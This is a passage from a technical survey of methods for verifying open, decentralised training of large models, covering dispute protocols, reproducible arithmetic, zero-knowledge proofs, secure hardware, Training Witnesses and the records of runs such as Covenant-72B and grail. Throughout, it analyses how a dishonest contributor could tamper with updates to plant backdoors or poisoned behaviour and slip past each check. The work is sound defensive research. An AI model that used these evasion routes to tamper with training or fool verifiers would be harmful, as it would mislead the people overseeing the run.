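The main drawback is the size of the logs. After compression, they took up 91 to 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2, although the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the millions of entries in each. The size grows with the number of tokens in a step, which was only 512 for GPT-2. At the same rate per token, a million-token step would need a log of roughly 40 GB, even for a model that small. The method looks impractical for large language models unless someone finds a way to predict which entries the auditor will need.

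A dishonest trainer that knows the auditor's GPU can use the rounding log to change the model slightly. It can find the $n$ places where the auditor will copy its rounding choice and pick among $2^n$ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let the trainer plant a backdoor of its choosing, because all of those models come from the correct data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer might achieve this way.

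### Settling a dispute without repeating the run

Once honest parties get identical results, they can compare hashes instead of measuring distances. This also lets a referee with an ordinary computer settle a dispute about a very large run. Suppose two parties start from the same weights, claim to have done the same 100,000 steps, and end with different weights. There must be a first step at which they diverged, and they can find it by halving:

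1. Compare the two hashes at step 50,000.
2. If they match, search the second half. If they differ, search the first half.
3. Repeat until a single step remains.

This takes 17 comparisons, since $2^{17}$ is just over 100,000. The referee then recomputes only the disputed step. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor repeats the training and uses the same search to find where the trainer departed from it. The auditor can then show a judge exactly where the trainer went wrong, and the judge can also catch an auditor who makes a false accusation.

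*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to large neural networks for Gensyn, the company that later trained OPEN-1B. Instead of halving the disputed range each round, the parties send up to about 100 hashes at once. In a run of 100,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 1,000 steps, then 10, then one. The parties must repeat the disputed stretches to produce the finer hashes, but this adds only about 1% to the training. Saving 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few terabytes. Saving only 20 takes less storage but raises the extra training to about 5%.

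Even one training step of a large model may be too much for the referee to recompute, so Verde continues the search within the step. A step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. Each party hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the parties disagree about an input, the referee can trace it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier output they both accepted. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee computes that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

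The guarantee requires at least one party to be honest, in which case the client accepts the correct result. If all the parties submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes all but one of the dishonest parties and accepts the remaining party's false result.

The method also requires at least two parties to do all of the training. In the example run, the organiser could give each update to two randomly chosen contributors, who would also need the same optimizer state. If contributor 7 had one accomplice among the other 19, each bad update would have an 18 in 19 chance of also going to an honest contributor, so at least one of the 10 would almost certainly be caught. Re-running 5% of submissions would give only a 40% chance of a catch, but duplicating every update doubles the computation.

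*TAO* (2025) describes a dispute protocol that lets results differ within a tolerance set for each kind of operation. The protocol narrows a dispute to a single operation. The parties then settle it by checking the result against a mathematical limit on rounding error or by a vote of a small committee, which must have an honest majority. Errors build up little within one operation, so the tolerances can be much tighter than for a whole segment. A cheat could presumably still use the full tolerance in every operation at every step.

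### What identical results cost

Verde's guarantee requires honest parties to get the same bits on any hardware, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operations. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so a GPU can safely compute many of them in parallel. RepOps keeps this parallelism but fixes the order of additions within each sum.

The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer than usual on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. This version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, which rules out most serious training. Donaghy and colleagues extended the approach to GPU clusters and shorter number formats with OPEN-1B. Results from the cluster now exactly match those from an ordinary processor or an Apple laptop.

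According to Rhyner and colleagues, that approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. Their system, CertiSum, avoids most of this slowdown by removing the rounding instead of fixing the order of additions. It works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number as one of 15 simple values multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 32 numbers. Adding products of such numbers is like adding whole numbers. If the running total always fits within the chip's 24 binary digits of precision, nothing needs rounding and every order gives the same answer. In a test with web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding. CertiSum uses a quick check to find results that are certain to be exact, and recomputes the rest with slower, exact arithmetic. For some operations, including attention, it uses the slower arithmetic from the start.

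After 200 steps of training on AMD and NVIDIA chips, the weights and optimizer states of a model with 8 billion weights matched to the last bit, though 200 steps is far short of a full run. For larger inputs, training took 12% to 61% longer than with ordinary MXFP4 but was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. Contributors with older graphics cards that can't compute in MXFP4 directly wouldn't get this speed.

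Getting the same result from the same kind of chip adds much less overhead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its entire training software repeatable with minimal loss of speed. For instance, parallel units that used to add to a shared total now each add to a separate one, and the software combines these totals in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues found that a fixed order slowed the backward pass of a widely used attention program by up to 37.9%, because the parallel units had to wait their turn to add. A better schedule made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast.

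| Method | Results match across | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeated runs on the same set-up | "Minimal" |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three NVIDIA GPU models | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus large logs |
| Arun and colleagues | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | 1.7–4.7 times, for a billion weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times |
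| Rhyner and colleagues | Recent AMD and NVIDIA data-centre chips | 1.1–1.6 times, for larger inputs |

The baselines differ, so the overheads are only roughly comparable. Hardware noise no longer has to spoil the check, because an organiser who accepts slower training can set the tolerance to zero. Even the smallest change by contributor 7 will then show up if someone re-runs the right update.

Somebody still has to re-run the training, and Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to certify individual steps of OPEN-1B until they have covered the whole run. This works best if someone tracks which steps remain. If the volunteers instead picked steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, they would miss about 37% of them. Getting that below 1% would take an average of about 4.6 checks per step.

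### Letting strangers check each other

The contributors to an open run already have the hardware and data needed for checking. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol in which they check each other while the run is going on, without a trusted organiser. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each participant's batch, so nobody can choose convenient data.
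2. Every participant computes a gradient and broadcasts hashes of it.
3. The participants merge the gradients using a rule that limits how far an unusual one can pull the result.
4. They jointly generate a new random number that no participant can predict or control.
5. That number selects some participants as validators and decides whose gradients they check. It also determines everyone's next batch.
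6. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of contributing one of its own to the next step.

A validator that finds a mismatch accuses the participant it checked, and all the other participants repeat the calculation. They ban the accused participant if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false, so a dishonest validator can't safely get rid of honest participants.

The participants must also check the merging, because each of them merges one slice of the gradient for everybody. A full check would require sending every gradient to every participant, so they instead commit to the merged slices and then draw a random direction. Each participant broadcasts how much its own gradient differs from the merged one in that direction, after applying the limit from step 3. If the merge was correct, these numbers add up to zero.

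In the main experiments, 16 participants trained an image classifier, and 7 of them began attacking at step 1,000. The protocol usually banned all seven within 150 steps. This fits a rough calculation that gives an average of about 37 steps, assuming that every attacker cheats at every step and that there is one validator at a time, who may be honest or dishonest. With one validator, the model recovered from every attack except one, in which the attackers kept their gradients within the normal range of variation. Recovering from that attack took two validators, or an eighth of the total computation.

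Contributor 7 would be harder to catch because it cheats so rarely. With one validator per round in the example run, each of its updates has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked by somebody else, so the chance of catching at least one of its 10 bad updates is 40%, as before. The attacks in the experiments were also meant to ruin the model's accuracy, and Gorbunov and colleagues measured whether accuracy recovered. They didn't test whether a planted behaviour would survive.

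The protocol has requirements that an open run may not meet. More than half of the participants must be honest, and everyone needs access to all the training data. Hashes also match only if the gradients are identical, so participants with different GPUs would need something like RepOps to avoid banning each other over rounding differences.

One person could also join under many names to gain a majority. To make this harder, Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that newcomers compute correct gradients for many steps in a row before their work counts. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power rather than on how many names it uses. But this wouldn't stop contributor 7, which does honest work in 990 of its 1,000 rounds. If a validator caught it in round 700 and banned it, the bad updates from earlier rounds would still be in the shared weights. To remove them, the organiser would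 have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the first bad update.

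## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware replace re-running?

Most of the checks so far need someone other than the contributor to repeat part of the training. With a cryptographic proof, contributor 7 would do the extra work itself, attaching a short proof to each update. The organiser could then confirm in under a second that the update came from the assigned data and the agreed training rule. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the data and intermediate results secret, although an open run that publishes everything hardly needs that.

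### Turning a training step into equations

The prover first rewrites the training step as a long list of small equations, called a circuit. Updating the weight from 0.500 to 0.498 in the earlier example takes two equations: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 for the size of the change and 0.500 − 0.002 = 0.498 for the new weight. Nearly all of the circuit's equations are for computing the gradient, which takes billions of multiplications in a large model.

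The prover runs the step, fills in every value in the circuit and encodes the values as polynomials. One false equation changes the result at almost every point, so the verifier only has to check a few random points. The verifier sees hashes of the weights before and after the step, a commitment to the data, and the training rule. It learns that the prover knows a batch, a gradient and an optimizer state that connect them, without seeing any of the three. This would also solve the problem of contributors' private optimizer states, because each step's proof has to start from the state where the previous step ended.

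The obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation needed to produce them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that proving one multiplication and addition in a GPU's number format takes about 90 equations. A single matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, would need about 50 trillion equations. At the proving speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would take about 14 hours to prove a matrix multiplication that one GPU computes in a few milliseconds.

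For whole numbers there is a shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm. To check that $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

With matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong $C$ almost certainly fails. But GPUs round intermediate results, and the two sides of the equation are rounded in different orders, so they can disagree even when $C$ is right. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, which means they prove a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally do.

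### How large a model can anyone prove?

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what a proof of training should guarantee and noted that general-purpose proof systems were far too slow to provide it. According to Liu and Sharma, a later system called zkDL proved each update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, each step of the example run would take up to 1,000 seconds to prove, and each contributor could spend three years proving its 100,000 steps.

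The largest models in this literature have about 13 billion weights, but nobody has proved their full training. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further. It also leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter is a product of two thin matrices:

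$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, in which $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, has only 65,536.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) uses the same restriction to prove an entire fine-tuning run. The trainer commits to the dataset, the starting model and the settings. Then either a public seed determines each batch, or the trainer keeps the choice of examples secret and proves that they belong to the committed dataset. The trainer proves each step separately and merges the proofs into one.

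On a server with several GPUs, proving a rank-8 step took 16.8 seconds and proving a rank-16 step took 31.2 seconds. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps takes about 47 hours. Merging their proofs took another 9 minutes, and a laptop checked the final proof in 0.18 seconds. When the researchers changed the learning rate or an optimizer setting partway through, the proof failed immediately. The converted arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

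The circuit also allows a tolerance, since it approximates some functions and accepts any result within a set error of the exact one. Contributor 7 could presumably push every adapter weight towards the edge of that range. But the limit applies to each value separately, so the contributor couldn't hide a large change to a few weights, as they could if the limit applied only to a single overall distance.

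*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the structure of an open run. Its proof covers each participant's local training and the central server's merge, and a trusted auditor vouches for the input data. For LeNet, the small digit-reading network from earlier experiments, proving one round takes roughly 150 seconds and produces a 70 kB proof. Proving a thousand rounds would take about 42 hours, while training the model on ordinary hardware takes minutes.

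Some systems save work by proving something weaker. Of those Rizzini and colleagues surveyed, two prove only that an update is within size limits, and one proves that the model reached a certain accuracy. Contributor 7 could meet either requirement with a tampered update of ordinary size.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, skip the training steps altogether. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a dataset, and the company that trains on it derives a vector $v_j$ for each layer from secret values tied to that signature. The company then proves that it correctly computed

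$$B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle$$

where $\Delta W_j$ is the change in the layer's weights and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Namazi and colleagues argue that this ties the model to the dataset. But any change in the weights has such a product with any vector. A company that held the signed dataset and trained on something else could apparently satisfy the same equations, so the proof seems to establish that the company had the data, which is much less than establishing that it used them.

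### The June 2026 proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training of the largest models while adding only a few percent to its cost. An earlier analysis had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training itself. Their design avoids most of that by proving only a sample of the arithmetic:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and an exact description of one training step.
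2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and supplies the values.
4. A *zkVM*, software that runs a program and outputs a proof that it ran correctly, compares those values with the published hashes and recomputes only the chosen entries.

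The same checking program works for any model, and eight small circuits handle the basic operations, such as multiplying and adding in the GPU's own number format. Only the private description of the training step changes between models.

This approach still requires re-running the training, but the developer now does it, and the auditor never sees the weights. The guarantee is also statistical. If 1% of a result's entries are changed, checking 4,605 random entries will miss the change with a probability of only $10^{-20}$, but if one entry in 10,000 is changed, the same check will miss it 63% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their argument for changes below 1% isn't a theorem.

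They estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but they have measured only some of it:

| Part | Overhead or cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated, assuming faster code than they have |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | About 0.3% | Estimated |
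| Proving the backward pass in GPU arithmetic | Included in the challenges | Never demonstrated, even with a million weights |
| Open-hardware device for hashing network traffic at full speed | Outside the developer's overhead | Open problem |

The challenge budget is small because it covers only a small part of the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, it allows 10 full-step proofs, each of which would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 7 hours, plus thousands of narrower checks. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years. They call the missing proof of the backward pass their biggest risk, because a fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol.

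Even a finished version wouldn't suit the example run. It assumes that an auditor can watch every connection between machines, and the proposal lists training across several sites, with different parties controlling the links, as an unsolved problem. The example run is an extreme case of this problem because it involves twenty strangers on home internet connections.

### Signed statements from secure chips

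A *trusted execution environment* takes a completely different route. It is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key rooted in the hardware. In simplified form, the signed statement, or attestation, is

$$q = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code}, \text{settings}, \text{initial state}),\ \text{nonce},\ \text{extra data}\big)$$

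The nonce is a fresh random number from the verifier, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The extra data can include hashes of the batch and of the resulting update if the program is written to add them. The organiser would check the signature, compare the program's hash with the expected one, and accept contributor 7's update without re-running any of the computation.

Secure hardware takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. Akgül and colleagues ran their data-selection code in a protected area as an extra safeguard, which added 3% to 6% to the running time. But training large models happens mostly on GPUs, and many systems leave that part unprotected. In the survey by Rizzini and colleagues, one system protects only the last layers of each participant's network, and another sends the matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The most complete design needs a kind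 of protected environment that no commodity chip offers.

The verifier also has to trust the hardware. Since 2025, security researchers have published several physical attacks in which someone with access to a server inserts a cheap device between the processor and its memory. These devices have let the researchers read or alter protected data on current server chips and, in some cases, recover the keys that sign attestations. With a stolen key, contributor 7 could sign a statement that it ran the organiser's program when it had run a different one.

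Chip makers generally don't intend these protections to withstand physical attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre whose operator has no reason to cheat, but in an open run the organiser is trying to check the same person who has physical access to the machine.

### Training Witnesses

In the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, a small program runs beside the training on the trainer's own computer. It records every step and occasionally makes the computer repeat one. Liu and Sharma call the record a tape. The system works without a secure chip and, in its fast version, without a mathematical proof of the training.

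Each entry on the tape contains short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step, hashes of the batch, a hash of the previous entry, and a signature. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it with a one-way function, so someone who obtained a later key couldn't re-sign earlier entries.

An ordinary hash of all the weights at every step would be slow, and rounding would break it. The program instead multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and stores a hash of the result. (A later verifier can repeat the multiplication on the finished model.) A change $\delta$ to one row of weights leaves the fingerprint untouched only if

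$$\delta Q = 0$$

If $Q$ has $l$ columns, any such change must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in the row. For a row of 4,096 weights and a fingerprint 1% as wide, the minimum is 42.

Once both sets of fingerprints are on the tape, a random draw determines whether to replay the step, with a 1% chance in the main tests. To replay it, the program subtracts the update from the new weights to recover the old ones and fetches a temporary copy of the old optimizer state. It then runs the declared training step and compares the fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. The trainer doesn't have to store checkpoints, and the verifier doesn't have to train anything. Since the same GPU runs the step both times, differences between chips don't affect the comparison.

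Liu and Sharma closed two loopholes in the declared step. They extract it as a compiled function with no hidden inputs, and they measure its size because a large enough program could contain secret training data. The tape also contains a fingerprint for every short run of tokens in every batch. Anyone can use these fingerprints to check whether a passage was in the training data, but they match only exact text, not paraphrases.

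They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, the system made training on two GPUs take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. When they secretly added, removed or replaced as much training text as published poisoning attacks need, the system almost always caught the change. This included added text, which Choi and colleagues' memorization tests usually miss.

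Those changes were spread evenly over the run, which gives the replays many chances to catch one. If contributor 7 tampered with all 100 local steps in each of its 10 bad updates, the replays would almost certainly hit at least one of the 1,000 bad steps. The chance would fall to about 10% if it tampered with only one step per update.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results. The matrix $Q$ is public, so an attacker can look for changes that leave the fingerprint unchanged. Each replay also compares a single weight, and it would detect such a change only if that weight were one of those altered. If 42 of a model's 2 billion weights are altered and each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of detection is about 1 in 5 billion per step.

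Liu and Sharma therefore tried the attack on a 100-million-weight model. They altered it to respond differently to chosen text while trying to keep its other behaviour and its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint still exposed the altered models they report. In a separate test, the changes that escaped detection barely affected the model's output. But they measured that effect on six artificial inputs, so they could have missed a backdoor, which would show only on its trigger.

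The scheme also depends on the recording program, which holds secret keys on a computer that the suspected cheat controls. For the formal argument, Liu and Sharma assume a zkVM proves that this program ran correctly. The version they timed instead uses *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that its owner supposedly can't extract the keys or change what it does. They present this as an engineering assumption, and cryptanalysts have broken earlier white-box designs. They tested security by giving an AI agent eight hours to forge a tape, and it failed, but they say this wasn't a full professional audit. An attacker with months to work would be a much harder test, and one who extracted the program's main signing key could probably forge tapes for any run.

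### What could volunteers use?

A volunteer with a gaming PC can't prove the full training of a large model, and won't be able to soon. Proving part of an adapter's training is more realistic. Akgül and colleagues' design includes computers with a single 24 GB graphics card, which prove only some of their steps and leave the organiser to merge the proofs. Memory would be tight, since a rank-8 step used 23.6 GB on the server. At the server's speed, proving 10 of the 100 local steps in a round would take about 3 minutes. An open run that trains all of a model's weights can't use this method.

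GPU attestation is mainly available on data-centre chips, which rules out most volunteers, and physical attacks are a further problem. Training Witnesses needs no special hardware, so it looks like the most practical of these methods for an open run. However, Liu and Sharma tested it only on data-centre GPUs, and an organiser would have to extend it to cover the merging of updates. Volunteers with little spare memory might also struggle with the extra copies of the optimizer state.

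Attestation, Training Witnesses and the full proofs of training all certify that the declared computation ran on the committed inputs, provided their assumptions hold. They do so even if those inputs were poisoned.

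## What do open training runs record today, and what does keeping it cost?

The organisers of Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, test whether each update makes the model better. They don't use mathematical proofs or secure hardware, and they don't re-run anybody's training. Organisers of other runs test different things, and most keep much less data than a verifier would need.

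### Rewarding useful updates

Anybody with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join Covenant-72B without approval. Each contributor trained for 30 steps, compressed the resulting update and uploaded it to its own cloud storage account. A validator then chose up to 20 updates per round, which all the participants downloaded and merged. The validator's main test, as Lidin and colleagues describe it, measures how far an update lowers the loss on a small sample of text:

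$$s = L(\theta) - L(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared weights and $\theta'$ is those weights after the update. If the loss falls from 2.310 to 2.307, the score is 0.003.

Scoring an update takes much less computation than re-running it. In 30 steps a contributor trains on 5,760 passages of text, and training on a passage takes about three times as much computation as measuring the loss on it. Re-running the update would therefore take as much computation as about 17,000 loss measurements. A validator that scores the update on 100 passages needs only 200, two per passage, or about 1% as many. The validator saves more computation by scoring only some contributors each round and keeping a running skill rating for everyone, similar to a chess rating. It also runs quick checks on all contributors, such as whether they are still in sync with the shared model, and scales their updates to a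 typical size so that no single one dominates the merge.

But a score like this can't support the computation claim. A contributor who used the wrong learning rate or skipped half the steps could still lower the loss, and an honest contributor could get a bad score by chance. Contributor 7's tampered updates consist mostly of real training, so they should lower the loss on ordinary text about as well as anyone else's. Its 990 honest updates would also earn it a good rating. Comparing an update's effect on assigned and random text gives the validator some evidence about the data, but a contributor could train on the assigned text and add some of its own.

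The organisers published intermediate and final checkpoints, and a public blockchain lists the contributors' identifiers. At least 70 identifiers appeared during the run, though an identifier can change owners. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update each round, and the validator admitted 16.9 of these updates. Redoing the merges therefore requires the list of admitted updates as well as the updates.

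A verifier also needs the settings that were actually used. The organisers had planned to lower the learning rate steadily, but they held it level for 13,500 steps because fewer contributors joined than expected. Later, when the loss stopped falling, they cut the second learning rate, which is used for merging, from 1 to 0.65. An organiser who publishes all the settings before round 1, as a verifier would like, may have to change them later, and the log should then include a dated entry for each change.

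The updates are the weakest part of the record. Other participants can read them, but the protocol requires them only until everyone has merged them, and each is stored in an account its author controls. Contributor 7 could presumably delete its 10 bad updates and leave the 990 good ones in place. Investigators would then need copies kept by another participant.

The organiser of a run may also leave. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the company behind Covenant-72B left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing the model, and other participants restarted the project from its public code. That code can't be used to recover updates from the original run that nobody saved.

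The successor project, Teutonic, judges submissions entirely by their usefulness. Participants submit whole models, and validators score each one on 10,000 samples, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. The model with the lowest loss becomes "king" and earns all the rewards until another model beats it. According to Teutonic's model card, the project prescribed no training script, dataset, duration or hardware. Proof-of-learning therefore has no declared computation to check. But nobody averages the models together, so a saved copy of every king would at least show what each winner changed.

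### Fingerprints of generated text

Some runs check computation, but only for part of the work. In grail, a reinforcement-learning project from the Covenant team, contributors use the current model to generate answers to problems, and a central trainer uses those answers to update the model. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a check that the answers came from the right model.

As a language model reads or writes a token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers called a hidden state. The contributor takes the 32 largest numbers in the list, rounds each one to a whole number $b_i$ between −15 and 15, and computes a fingerprint:

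$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i\, b_i$$

The multipliers $r_i$ are random whole numbers between −127 and 127 that both sides know. The validator runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares fingerprints at 16 positions, with a tolerance for hardware noise. It checks only a sample of the answers.

A fingerprint can take 121,921 values, of which the validator accepts about 201. Templar Research calculates from this that a random guess has a 0.16% chance of passing at one position and practically no chance of passing at all 16 positions. This slightly understates a forger's chances, because sums of random terms cluster around zero and a forger could guess values near zero. But even with a 5% chance at each position, the probability of passing at all 16 would be about $10^{-21}$.

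Some contributors cheated by writing answers with a smaller model, then running the correct model once over the finished text to get genuine fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to slip in the solution. The fingerprints showed only that the correct model had processed the text, not that it had written it. Templar Research therefore added a second test, which measures how likely the correct model was to choose each token. Text from a smaller model contains too many unlikely tokens. This test sometimes fails honest work, so it leads to a ban only if many of a contributor's answers fail, whereas a single wrong fingerprint leads to a ban of about two hours.

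The checks run one window, or about six minutes, behind. The trainer uses the answers while the validators are still checking them, so a bad batch can influence the model for one window. The validators also don't check the trainer's own updates. Hand-picked answers would probably pass both tests, because they were generated by the right model.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used a similar fingerprint called TOPLOC in its later reinforcement-learning run, INTELLECT-2. TOPLOC needs about 8 bytes per token, according to Templar Research, and grail needs 4 bytes for each token it checks.

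Checkpoints and answers both go into shared cloud storage, and the answers take up little of it. The busiest contributor produced about 7,000 answers per window. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, and each token takes 4 bytes plus 4 for its fingerprint, that is 56 MB per window, or 13 GB per day. A 16-bit checkpoint of grail's 1.5-billion-weight model takes 3 GB, so saving one every window takes 720 GB per day. An organiser who wants to repeat the check later has to keep both, because the fingerprints can only be checked with the exact checkpoint that produced them.

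### When nobody holds the whole model

In the example run, every contributor has a complete copy of the model. Node-0, a public run by the company Pluralis, instead split a 7.5-billion-weight model into stages of a few layers each, so that people with ordinary gaming GPUs could take part. The run had 303 active participants and lasted over three weeks. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes its only check as a weak test of the integrity of the contributors' code. Intact code can still receive bad data, and the check does not compare the results with a second computation.

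Replaying Node-0 would be difficult even for an organiser who had saved a lot of data, because gradient averaging often failed partway. Suppose three workers hold copies of the same stage, and each averages one third of that stage's gradient. If one drops out halfway, its third doesn't get averaged, so the other two continue with different values for that part and their weights drift apart. In some cases, a worker averaged with only 10% of its peers. Every fifth step, the workers averaged some of their weights to limit the drift.

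As a result, there was no single set of shared weights at the end of a round. The stages' step counts also differed, so Snewin and colleagues at Pluralis saved each stage's weights by clock time. These checkpoints are good enough for using the model or resuming its training. To reproduce the training between two checkpoints, a verifier would also need to know which worker processed each batch and which parts of each average succeeded. Nobody could have listed these in advance, because the software chose workers by speed during training.

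*Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a larger experiment, which the company Macrocosmos ran in mid-2026. Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-weight model split into 16 stages, with three copies of each stage, on 48 rented GPUs in five US data centres. The run lasted about two days and covered only 1.1 billion tokens. It wasn't an open training run, because Macrocosmos controlled the machines, and Cruz lists accepting untrusted contributors as a later step. The report doesn't describe a training log or any check on the workers.

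A log for such a run could record each batch's route in 4 bytes, since a choice of three workers at each of 16 stages gives about 43 million possible routes. Checking one worker without re-running the other 15 stages would take much more space, because the verifier would need the intermediate results that the worker received from its neighbours. In Orion-100B, each transfer took 2.2 MB even after 64-fold compression.

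### What central projects publish

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run from Nous Research's Psyche project, were trained over the internet but accepted only approved participants, as Lidin and colleagues point out. Both have published checkpoints. Approving participants lowers the risk of a hostile contributor, but it doesn't give outsiders anything to re-run.

Centrally run projects can publish more because they have less to keep track of. Pythia's public checkpoints and data order allowed Choi and colleagues to run their memorization tests on it. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* uses public checkpoints from K2, the LLM360 project's 65-billion-weight model, to compare the Covenant team's model with K2 at similar stages of training. Neither use requires repeating a training step exactly. Of the models compared here, only OPEN-1B was designed to allow that, and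 Gensyn trained it without opening the run to strangers.

| Run | Who can take part | Records described | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | Public checkpoints, identifiers on a blockchain, updates in contributors' own accounts | Usefulness, and roughly whether they used the assigned data |
| Teutonic | Anyone | Competing models and their scores | Usefulness |
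| grail | Anyone | Checkpoints and answers in shared storage, identifiers on a blockchain | Computation of the answers |
| Node-0 | Anyone with a suitable GPU | Checkpoints of each stage by clock time | Integrity of the code |
| Pythia | Its developer | Public checkpoints and data order | No contributors to check |
| OPEN-1B | Its developer | Everything needed to repeat a step | Computation, by re-running |

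None of the open runs in the table needs old updates to continue training, so keeping them is purely an expense for the organiser.

### The storage bill

Jia and colleagues give a simple formula for the size of their log:

$$\text{size} = \frac{E \cdot S}{k}\,|W|$$

The fraction is the number of checkpoints, and $|W|$ is the size of each one. A trainer who wants to allow later checks must also store the dataset. For the small classifier ResNet-20, a 32-bit checkpoint takes about 1 MB. Over the whole run, saving one per epoch takes about 0.2 GB, and saving one after every step takes 84 GB, which fits on a phone.

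The model in the example run is about 37,000 times larger. One 32-bit checkpoint takes 40 GB, so the 100 shared checkpoints take 4 TB. These record only the merged model. To check individual contributors, a verifier also needs each contributor's weights after every 100 local steps. The formula gives 20,000 checkpoints, or 800 TB. Jia and colleagues suggest saving 16-bit numbers, which would halve this to 400 TB. The 20,000 submitted updates also take 400 TB at 16 bits, since each one stores the same information as a difference in weights.

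Rounding the checkpoints works well if the verifier allows a tolerance, but not in a run whose steps repeat to the last bit, because the verifier would start from slightly different weights and end with slightly different ones. Saving the updates at 16 bits avoids this problem if the contributors submit 16-bit updates and the organiser merges those same numbers.

Slow connections give open runs another reason to shrink their updates. Many of Node-0's participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, and even at that speed a 20 GB update takes about 27 minutes to upload. Covenant-72B sent only 64 out of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The same method would cut an update in the example run to about 270 MB, which would take 22 seconds to upload at the same speed, and all 20,000 updates would fit in 5.5 TB. Hundredfold compression would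 reduce the total to 4 TB. The organiser has to compress the updates before merging them, because compressing the log afterwards would discard changes that had already gone into the model.

Storage prices vary, so the table assumes a round $20 per terabyte per month.

| Record of the example run | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data order, from a seed | A few bytes | Nothing |
| Data order, as a full list | About 3 GB | Under $1 |
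| 100 shared checkpoints, 32-bit | 4 TB | $960 |
| All updates, compressed a hundredfold | 4 TB | $960 |
| All updates, 16-bit | 400 TB | $96,000 |
| Every contributor's optimizer state, every 10 rounds | 160 TB | $38,400 |
| Every contributor's optimizer state, every round | 1.6 PB | $384,000 |

(The full list assumes 192 examples per batch and an 8-byte number for each. The optimizer state consists of two 32-bit averages per weight, or 80 GB per contributor.)

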